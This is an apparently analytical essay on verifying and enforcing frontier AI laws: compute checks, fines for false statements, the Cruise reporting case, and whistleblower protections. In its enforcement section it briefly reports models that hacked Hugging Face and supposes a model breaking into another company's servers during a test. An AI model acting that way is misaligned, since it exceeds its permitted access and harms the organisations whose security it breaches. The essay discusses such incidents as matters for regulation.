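According to the UN brief, the amount and allocation of compute can be verified now or will be soon. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, is less optimistic in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and thinks the technical tools are not ready yet. If countries agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellite images to catch cheating.

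The two assessments mostly concern different tasks. Counting chips and chip-hours requires access to ordinary records, but proving what a particular chip did, to someone who does not trust its owner, requires equipment that researchers are still developing. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, describes a system that would link each pass of data through a model to a particular machine and time. It would also repeat computations on several trusted machines, cut the data center off from outside networks and wipe the chips' memory to keep anyone from hiding work there.

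Checking a training threshold is probably one of the harder uses of this technology. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two goals. One is to confirm that chips only run approved models and do no training. The other, which Lui considers arguably more demanding, is to confirm that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. The four AI laws allow training of any size, so regulators would need the second kind of check.

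States could still begin with simpler records. For example, a state could ask every developer with more than 8,000 advanced chips to report its chip-hours and its largest model's training compute, then compare those figures with cloud and purchase records. This check would miss a careful deception but catch large undercounts. It would also produce written figures from developers just below the reporting threshold, who currently file nothing.

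### Training across many small sites

Most of these checks depend on frontier training happening in large, conspicuous data centers. Rahman estimates that a developer could instead spread training over many small sites, but that this would cost much more, reaching billions of dollars for a run at the American threshold.

It would not make sense to pay that much just to avoid SB 53, because the maximum fine is $1 million per violation and a developer might be able to avoid the law for free by choosing a favorable method of counting. Small sites would matter more under a law or treaty that banned large training runs. Rahman rated six possible countermeasures.

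| Countermeasure | Effect on companies and other private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration of sites with a lot of chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
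| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

The ratings are Rahman's judgments, not trial results. A registry scores well because a scattered operation is less efficient and needs more chips, which gives officials more purchases to notice. It would be less effective if a developer could add older, unregistered chips.

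The memory rule would require registration of any site with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed chip memory, the amount in 16 H100 chips, even if the site's computing speed was below the limit. Rahman estimates that this would raise the cost of secretly training a model with 10^25 FLOP by about half. Ordinary research workstations and typical AI servers would remain exempt.

Short-notice inspections have a precedent in arms control. The United States and Russia carried out 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022. If an AI developer spread its work across several small sites, inspectors who found one might discover evidence of the others. Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at the same time, because a developer could otherwise lose one site and keep operating the rest.

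Banks already look for customers who split large transactions into smaller ones to avoid reporting rules. Investigators could look for the same pattern in orders for chips, buildings and electricity.

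## Penalties and liability for false statements

A cross-check can show that a developer's figure is wrong. To punish the developer, a regulator also needs a law that prohibits the false statement and enough evidence to prove a violation. California's SB 53 prohibits some false statements about AI risk, but it may not cover a false compute figure.

### What SB 53 prohibits

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risks from their frontier models or about how they manage those risks. It also bans large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and followed their frameworks. Both bans make an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith, as long as they were also reasonable in the situation.

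The bans also cover statements outside the documents that developers have to file, so an interview or a blog post could violate them. In a comment on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a reader argues that companies will therefore avoid talking about catastrophic risk. That is plausible for interviews, which are optional, but large developers must summarize their risk assessments in their transparency reports.

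The bans cover a narrower range of subjects. If Norvale exaggerates how rarely its model gives bad medical advice to individual patients, the bans probably do not apply, because harm to individual patients falls far short of the law's definition of catastrophic risk. They may not cover a false compute figure either, because a statement such as "This model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train" describes a training run rather than a risk.

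If the true total was above 10^26, the attorney general could more easily sue Norvale for failing to publish a transparency report. The good-faith exception would not protect Norvale from that claim, because it covers only statements. A large developer could therefore owe a penalty for an honest miscount, although the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

The maximum penalty under California's law on large AI models is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. According to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A developer with $20 million in revenue that lies about the risks of its frontier model breaks the law but does not face the fine.

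Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception in the same round of changes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### Fines in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York made a similar cut. Its original law allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the 2026 amendment reduced these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Illinois chose the same amounts, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

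| | California | New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who can seek or impose it | Attorney general, in court | Attorney general, in court | European Commission |
| Protection for honest mistakes | Statements made in good faith that were reasonable | Same as California | No fine unless the provider was at least negligent |
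| Available from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |

If Norvale makes three separate false statements, it could owe $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. The New York figure applies only if the second and third statements count as later violations even when the state sues over all three at once. A court might instead reserve the higher fine for a developer that has already lost a case.

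New York and Illinois also let an agency charge a large developer $1,000 a day for not correcting false information in its ownership statement. In New York, the agency must first give notice and hold a hearing, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The EU's rules cover false compute figures much more clearly. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". It gained this power on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. Providers whose models were already on the market when those duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

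The two maximums are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a laboratory with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its turnover. However, the fine must be proportionate, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. A separate rule, described in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, caps fines for misleading national authorities in reply to a request at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

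### What the government has to prove

In a false-statement case, the government generally has to identify a statement and show that it was false or misleading and that the error was material. Some laws also require proof of what the speaker knew or intended.

A large case can fail for lack of a specific false or misleading statement. County and city prosecutors in California sued Purdue Pharma and other opioid companies over marketing that they said had worsened addiction. They lost at trial partly because they could not prove that any particular marketing statement was false or deceptive, according to Steptoe's *2023 Annual Overview of California's Unfair Competition Law*. An attorney general who thinks Norvale's system card gives too favorable an impression would similarly have to identify the misleading sentences.

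An error is material if it would matter to the people relying on the statement. SB 53 does not define the term. Reporting 9.1 × 10^25 operations instead of 9.2 × 10^25 would probably be immaterial. Reporting 9 × 10^25 instead of 1.2 × 10^26 would hide that the model was above the threshold.

The laws differ most on state of mind. New York's original text prohibited "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in required documents, according to Orrick (2026). The final version prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as California's law does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

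Suppose Norvale reports that 2% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon succeeded, when the true rate was 20%.

| How the error happened | California | New York's original wording | EU, if Norvale gave the figure to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvale checked carefully, but its testing software had a hidden fault | Probably no violation | No violation | Probably no fine |
| An employee copied the number from an old spreadsheet and nobody checked it | Violation if this was unreasonable | No violation | Fine possible for negligence |
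| Norvale knew that the rate was 20% | Violation | Violation | Fine possible for an intentional breach |

SB 53's exception, shown in the second row, applies only if the developer's statement was both honest and reasonable, so it does not protect a developer that was sincere but careless.

### Opinions and numbers

It is usually easier to disprove a number than an opinion such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate".

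| | "Training took 9 × 10^25 operations" | "We believe our safeguards are adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| What would show that it is false | Logs with a total of 1.2 × 10^26 | Evidence that the company did not believe it |
| Where to look | Training logs, cloud bills | Internal messages, test results, testimony |
| Likely defense | The law does not count some of the work | Experts disagree about what is adequate |
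| Is it clearly about catastrophic risk? | No | Yes, if the safeguards are against such risks |

In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about what companies tell investors, the US Supreme Court held that a statement of opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold the opinion, if the statement contains a false fact, or if it leaves out facts about the opinion's basis that would change how a reasonable investor understood it. California's courts would not have to apply this test to SB 53, but it is a sensible guide.

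Norvale's statement would be much riskier under the *Omnicare* test if the company had never tested the safeguards, because a reader would assume it had some basis for its belief. The statement would also be easier to attack if Norvale had written "after independent testing, we believe our safeguards are adequate", since the state could find out whether that testing took place. A company that wants to avoid liability therefore has a reason to leave out the details that would let readers check its opinion.

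It can also be hard to prosecute a developer over a number it reported. If Norvale left synthetic data out of its total, it could argue that the figure was correct under SB 53's definition. The state would have a stronger case if Norvale had published its counting method and then not followed it.

California's attorney general can subpoena records during an investigation, which partly makes up for the lack of routine inspections. But a subpoena only helps if the records exist, and SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents but not training logs.

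### False statements to federal agencies

A developer that complies with the AI laws can still be liable under older, more general laws. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. It also covers hiding a material fact through a trick or scheme. The law applies to unsworn statements and to information that a company volunteers.

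An individual can go to prison for up to five years. A company generally faces a fine of up to $500,000, or twice its gain from the crime if that is more. If Norvale saved $5 million by giving the Commerce Department false test results, the fine could reach $10 million, ten times California's maximum. But prosecutors would have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that someone at Norvale knew the results were false.

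A report that goes only to a state agency would not normally fall under section 1001. That could change for incident reports, because SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of the state requirement. A developer that chose to report under the federal rule and lied to a federal agency could face criminal charges.

### Securities law

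US securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors about material facts. The main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers private sales of shares as well as public ones, so it already applies when an AI developer raises money from venture capitalists. A violation requires proof that the company intended to deceive investors or, in most courts, was reckless.

The standard is stricter for companies that go public, as some AI developers are preparing to do. Before selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement that describes its business and risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material error or omission in that document without proving that the company knew about it.

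Suppose Norvale sells 100 million shares at $50 each, and its registration statement falsely says that outside evaluators found no serious risks in its best model. When this is revealed, the share price falls to $40. Investors could claim up to $1 billion in damages, a thousand times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. Norvale could reduce the damages by showing that part of the fall had other causes.

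However, securities law protects investors, not the public. If a false statement about biological risk does not affect the value of the developer's shares, investors may have no case. Courts also dismiss many claims based on vague, optimistic statements, such as "safety is at the heart of everything we do", because no reasonable investor would rely on them.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has already penalized companies for false claims about AI. In March 2024 it settled with the investment adviser Delphia for $225,000. Delphia had claimed for years that its machine learning used clients' data to choose investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that this was false, but kept making the claim. SEC examiners can inspect an adviser's records without first suspecting fraud, and SB 53 gives no state agency a similar power over AI developers.

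In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine. In both cases, the false claim was about what a product did, which investigators could check, rather than an overconfident statement about the company's own safety.

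### Consumer protection

Penalties under California's consumer laws can be far larger than those under SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits misleading advertising and incorporates the state's separate False Advertising Law, as Steptoe's *California's Unfair Competition Law* explains. Courts can impose a penalty for each violation under each law, and one misleading leaflet can lead to thousands of violations.

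The California Court of Appeal's *California v. Johnson & Johnson* describes how this works. A trial court found that the company and its subsidiaries had misstated, minimized or left out the health risks of surgical mesh in their instructions and marketing. It counted 153,351 violations of one law and 121,844 of the other, at $1,250 each:

(153,351 + 121,844) × $1,250 ≈ $344 million

The appeal court reduced the total to about $302 million in 2022.

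If Norvale advertised to 200,000 Californian customers a safety test that never happened, the penalty under one of these laws would be $250 million at the same rate. SB 53 would not prevent such a lawsuit, because its duties add to those under other laws. Local prosecutors, as well as the attorney general, can bring consumer cases, as they did against Purdue.

The laws would be much less useful against a false statement in a confidential summary for the state, because no customer would have seen it. A court might also decide that a long technical system card is not advertising.

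### Cruise's incomplete crash report

Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, is the closest precedent for a technology company misreporting a safety incident. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but still ran over her, then stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

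The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical difficulties kept the relevant part from playing, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California).

Cruise gave NHTSA the full video that day. But its written report, due within a day of the crash, left out the dragging, and so did a second report on October 11. NHTSA's *Consent Order* notes that Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on November 3.

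Cruise also did not mention the dragging when it phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. The commission's staff learned on October 11 that the Department of Motor Vehicles was trying to get a longer video, and they received the full video on October 19. Five days later, Cruise wrote in a blog post that it had "proactively shared information" with regulators. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) called this claim misleading.

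| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | October 2023 | Immediate suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million and at least two years of extra reporting |
| Federal prosecutors | November 2024 | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The utilities commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days the company withheld information, a total of $112,500. Cruise had first offered $75,000. Regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

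In the criminal case, Cruise admitted that it had provided a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors filed a charge but agreed not to pursue it if Cruise paid the fine, cooperated with investigations, set up a safety compliance program and reported on it every year. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible.

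The three fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million Cruise paid to settle with the pedestrian. Losing its permits probably hurt the company much more. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists misrepresented safety information among the reasons for the suspension, along with a finding that the cars were unsafe. Cruise then halted driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reported. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

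None of the three state AI laws lets an agency suspend a frontier model because its developer lied about it. The European Commission can do something similar by ordering a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Cruise's omission was also easier to prove than a similar one would be under SB 53. NHTSA's form called for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", so a report that stopped at the first impact was clearly incomplete. The California law requires AI developers to provide a "short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident". A developer could leave out an embarrassing detail and argue that it had kept the statement short.

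The utilities commission had another advantage, because its rule against misleading the commission covers the omission of essential facts and does not require intent. Only the criminal charge depended on Cruise's intent. A state that wants accurate incident reports could adopt both a detailed form and a civil penalty that does not depend on intent.

### Enforcement of the AI laws so far

Regulators have had little time to use the new penalties. California could seek them from January 2026 and the European Commission could impose them from August, while New York and Illinois have to wait until 2027. The Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke its own framework would be a useful test of SB 53, but as of mid-September California had not ruled on it.

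The law did not apply to the most serious publicly known incident of its first year, in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Constantin reported that it also did not apply to similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later.

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. It was the first major AI developer to ask for changes. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

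These changes would extend the law to more incidents, but they would not by themselves raise the $1 million maximum or give California a way to check what developers report. They could still make false denials easier to punish. Suppose one of Norvale's models breaks into another company's servers during a test and nobody is hurt. Current law does not require Norvale to report this. If Norvale publicly claims that none of its models has escaped a test, the attorney general has to prove that the claim is materially misleading about catastrophic risk. If developers had to report such break-ins, the state could penalize Norvale for failing to report one.

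## Whistleblowers as a check on company reports

California can punish a developer for a false or missing report only if the attorney general learns of it, and the developer's own staff are the most likely to know. Suppose Norvale counts 9.5 × 10^25 operations for its largest model and files nothing. One of its engineers remembers that the final pretraining run started from a copy of the model saved during an earlier run, which Norvale had labeled as discarded. Training up to that copy took another 10^25 operations, so the true total is 1.05 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. No public document shows this, but the engineer could explain it in a short email.

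Employees can also know how a report changed between drafts. If a tester wrote that a model gave "substantial" help with a biological weapon and a manager changed the word to "limited", the public sees only the second version.

### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's Labor Code. The chapter protects "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not retaliate against them for reporting certain information, or use a contract or policy to stop them from reporting it.

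To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. An employee whose reasonable belief turns out to be wrong is still protected.

Covered employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists, watchdog groups, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports to that office.

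Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share the reports quarterly with officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in them. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, because if only six people saw a test result, a manager can probably guess who complained about it.

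An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action without the report. The court can order the developer to stop retaliating even before the trial. If the developer loses, the court can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

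### Who lost coverage

Norvale's engineer probably isn't a covered employee, because she trains models and does not assess their risks. An accountant who pays the cloud bills probably isn't one either. The new chapter therefore mostly doesn't cover the people who know the most about a compute total.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on serious risks, but the final law covers only employees. The Assembly made its last major amendments on September 5, 2025, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Excluding contractors matters for the accuracy of company reports because many outside testers are contractors, who may know when a developer has softened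 their findings.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticizes SB 53 for protecting safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic. An employee who expects a model to kill 20 people, below the law's threshold of 50, would be protected only for reporting a violation of law.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that it adds to older protections rather than replacing them. It explicitly preserves Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee in California who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency or a manager. Luskin (2025) criticized SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but called it a step forward for protecting internal reports and making companies tell employees about their rights.

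That reply is fairly strong for misreporting. If Norvale should have published a transparency report and did not, it broke the law, so section 1102.5 protects the engineer who reports it. It may even protect her better than the new chapter, which binds only frontier developers. If a court decided that the earlier run did not count, Norvale would not be a frontier developer, and nobody there could rely on the chapter. Section 1102.5 binds ordinary employers too. The reply is much weaker for contractors, and for employees who see a danger that breaks no law.

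### Illinois, the EU and Congress

Davis Wright Tremaine lists stronger whistleblower protections among the ways Illinois goes beyond the other states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* copies most of California's rules for covered employees, but also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. That clause does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so an employee who told a journalist could argue that it applied.

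Illinois's AI law leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. It also gives private individuals no right to sue, so an employee would have to sue under the state's general whistleblower act.

In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports of AI Act violations. The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which requires member states to ban retaliation, has applied to such reports since August 2026. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Anyone with inside knowledge can write to the AI Office, but an engineer in San Francisco may not be able to use a European country's law against an American employer.

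The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used this standard for government employees for decades and courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe.

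| | California | Illinois | EU | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents; others under older law | The same group, plus any employee who reports a violation in good faith | Employees, former staff, contractors, job applicants | Employees; a 2026 amendment would add contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic only | Substantial and specific, under the general act | Mostly not covered | Substantial and specific |
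| If the employer retaliates | Lawsuit, early court order, legal fees | Lawsuit under the general act | Remedies under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 2027 | In force since August 2026 | Not law |

Legisletter's *S. 1792*, last updated in June 2026, lists no action on the bill since its referral to a committee. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

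The federal bill would help whistleblowers who report inaccurate compute figures less than those who report dangers. Undercounting compute is not dangerous in itself, and breaking a California reporting rule does not violate federal law, so Norvale's engineer might still have to rely on state law.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

The best evidence on whether insiders expose false reports comes from finance. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed the ones that looked frivolous, and searched news and legal records to find who first exposed each fraud.

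Employees exposed 17% of the frauds that companies didn't reveal themselves, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%. These figures cover only detected frauds, so they can't show what share of all frauds employees expose.

The 17% is also low considering that at least a few employees know about almost any large fraud. In most of these cases, they stayed silent or somebody else spoke first. Staying silent was often prudent, since 82% of the employees whose names became public said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties.

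A small chance that each person will speak can still add up. Suppose 20 people at Norvale know about the undercount and each has a 3% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97^20 ≈ 46%

If only five people know, the chance of exposure falls to 14%. A company can reduce its risk by telling fewer people, though a training run on thousands of chips is hard to keep within a very small group. Both figures are far above the 0.8% chance that would deter Norvale's $5 million omission under the EU's maximum fine, but neither is high enough to deter it under California's.

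Whistleblowing may also improve later reports. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had made whistleblowing allegations with similar companies that had faced none. Misreporting fell more at the companies that had faced allegations, and the difference lasted at least two years.

### What AI insiders have disclosed

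The first widely known disclosures were about contracts that kept people quiet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter objecting that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They also objected that whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

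In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to give up any reward for reporting to federal officials and to get the company's consent before giving those officials confidential information. SEC rules prohibit companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI said that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed a ban on criticizing the company from its exit paperwork. Senator Chuck Grassley later cited the alleged use of such agreements as a reason for his bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

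One of Kokotajlo's claims led Microsoft to correct a false statement. He told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but after the article appeared, it acknowledged that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. Although Microsoft made this denial to a newspaper rather than in a report required by law, outsiders could hardly have disproved it without an insider.

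The cases from 2026 are less clear. In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53's burden-of-proof rule is meant for disputes like this, but it would help only a covered employee who had reported a violation of SB 53 or a catastrophic danger, and her concerns, as reported, were about neither.

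David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). In November, the news site Axios interviewed more than two dozen anonymous sources about debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some employees worried that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely (Wright, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*). The public has very little other information about these models.

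Restrictive contracts have not disappeared either. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) described frustration among Google DeepMind's London staff over clauses that restrict criticism of the company for life. Google says it does not apply them to former employees and has changed its contracts for new hires, but researchers want it to change the old agreements too, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). SB 53 does not protect public criticism, so it would not clearly prohibit such a clause as long as the clause let covered employees go to officials.

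No employee appears to have shown publicly that an AI developer gave a regulator a false compute figure or failed to file a required report. This is weak evidence that none has done so privately, because California exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The state's attorney general must publish anonymized information about these reports every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Even a count of the reports would show whether employees are using the law.

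### Rewards and company shares

Some American laws reward whistleblowers financially. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and usually keeps 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and such lawsuits are common, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways too, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

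Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, reduced this problem by comparing lawsuits under the same act. They used appeals court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. When the financial incentive was stronger, people filed more lawsuits. The government also investigated longer and joined and settled a larger share of the cases. If money had mainly attracted weak claims, those shares should have fallen.

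The AI laws protect whistleblowers but don't pay them. Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law offers a reward, and the Illinois law sends the penalties to a fund for the attorney general. The EU's directive does not require member states to offer rewards.

A reward based on California's fines would be small. In cases with sanctions above $1 million, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects. At 30%, the reward from SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked. The same share of a $600 million fine in the EU would be $180 million, but a reward that large might lead an employee to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it.

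Shares give many employees a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). An employee with 0.001% of the company would have had $15 million in shares. If a whistleblower's report cut the share price by 2%, that employee would lose $300,000, as much as the hypothetical Californian reward would pay.

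A stock market listing also makes it easier in some ways for employees to speak out. Once employees are free to sell their shares, the company has less power over their savings than OpenAI had over Kokotajlo's. And if a false report misled investors, an employee could take it to the SEC, which does pay rewards.

### False accusations and leaked secrets

An employee may misunderstand what they saw. Norvale's engineer might not know that the company restarted the final run from scratch after she left the project, in which case the original count was right. The attorney general could settle the question by requesting the training logs, so a mistake need not do much harm if the investigation stays confidential. The mistake could do far more harm if she went to a newspaper first.

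Someone who expects to be fired could also file a report to look like a victim of retaliation. SB 53 limits this by requiring employees to have reasonable cause for a report. A court order to stop retaliation under the law also does not prevent the developer from disciplining or firing the employee for unrelated conduct. The EU's directive goes further by requiring member states to penalize people who knowingly report false information. Penalizing every mistaken report would be much riskier, because employees rarely have enough access to be certain.

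Whistleblowers, like auditors, could leak trade secrets, but the risk is lower when they report to officials than when they report to the press. California's attorney general must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. A 2016 federal law also gives people, including contractors, immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

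A whistleblower can report an undercount without revealing much secret information. Norvale's engineer would need to give the attorney general the name of the model, the run it started from and the two totals, and officials could then request the logs.
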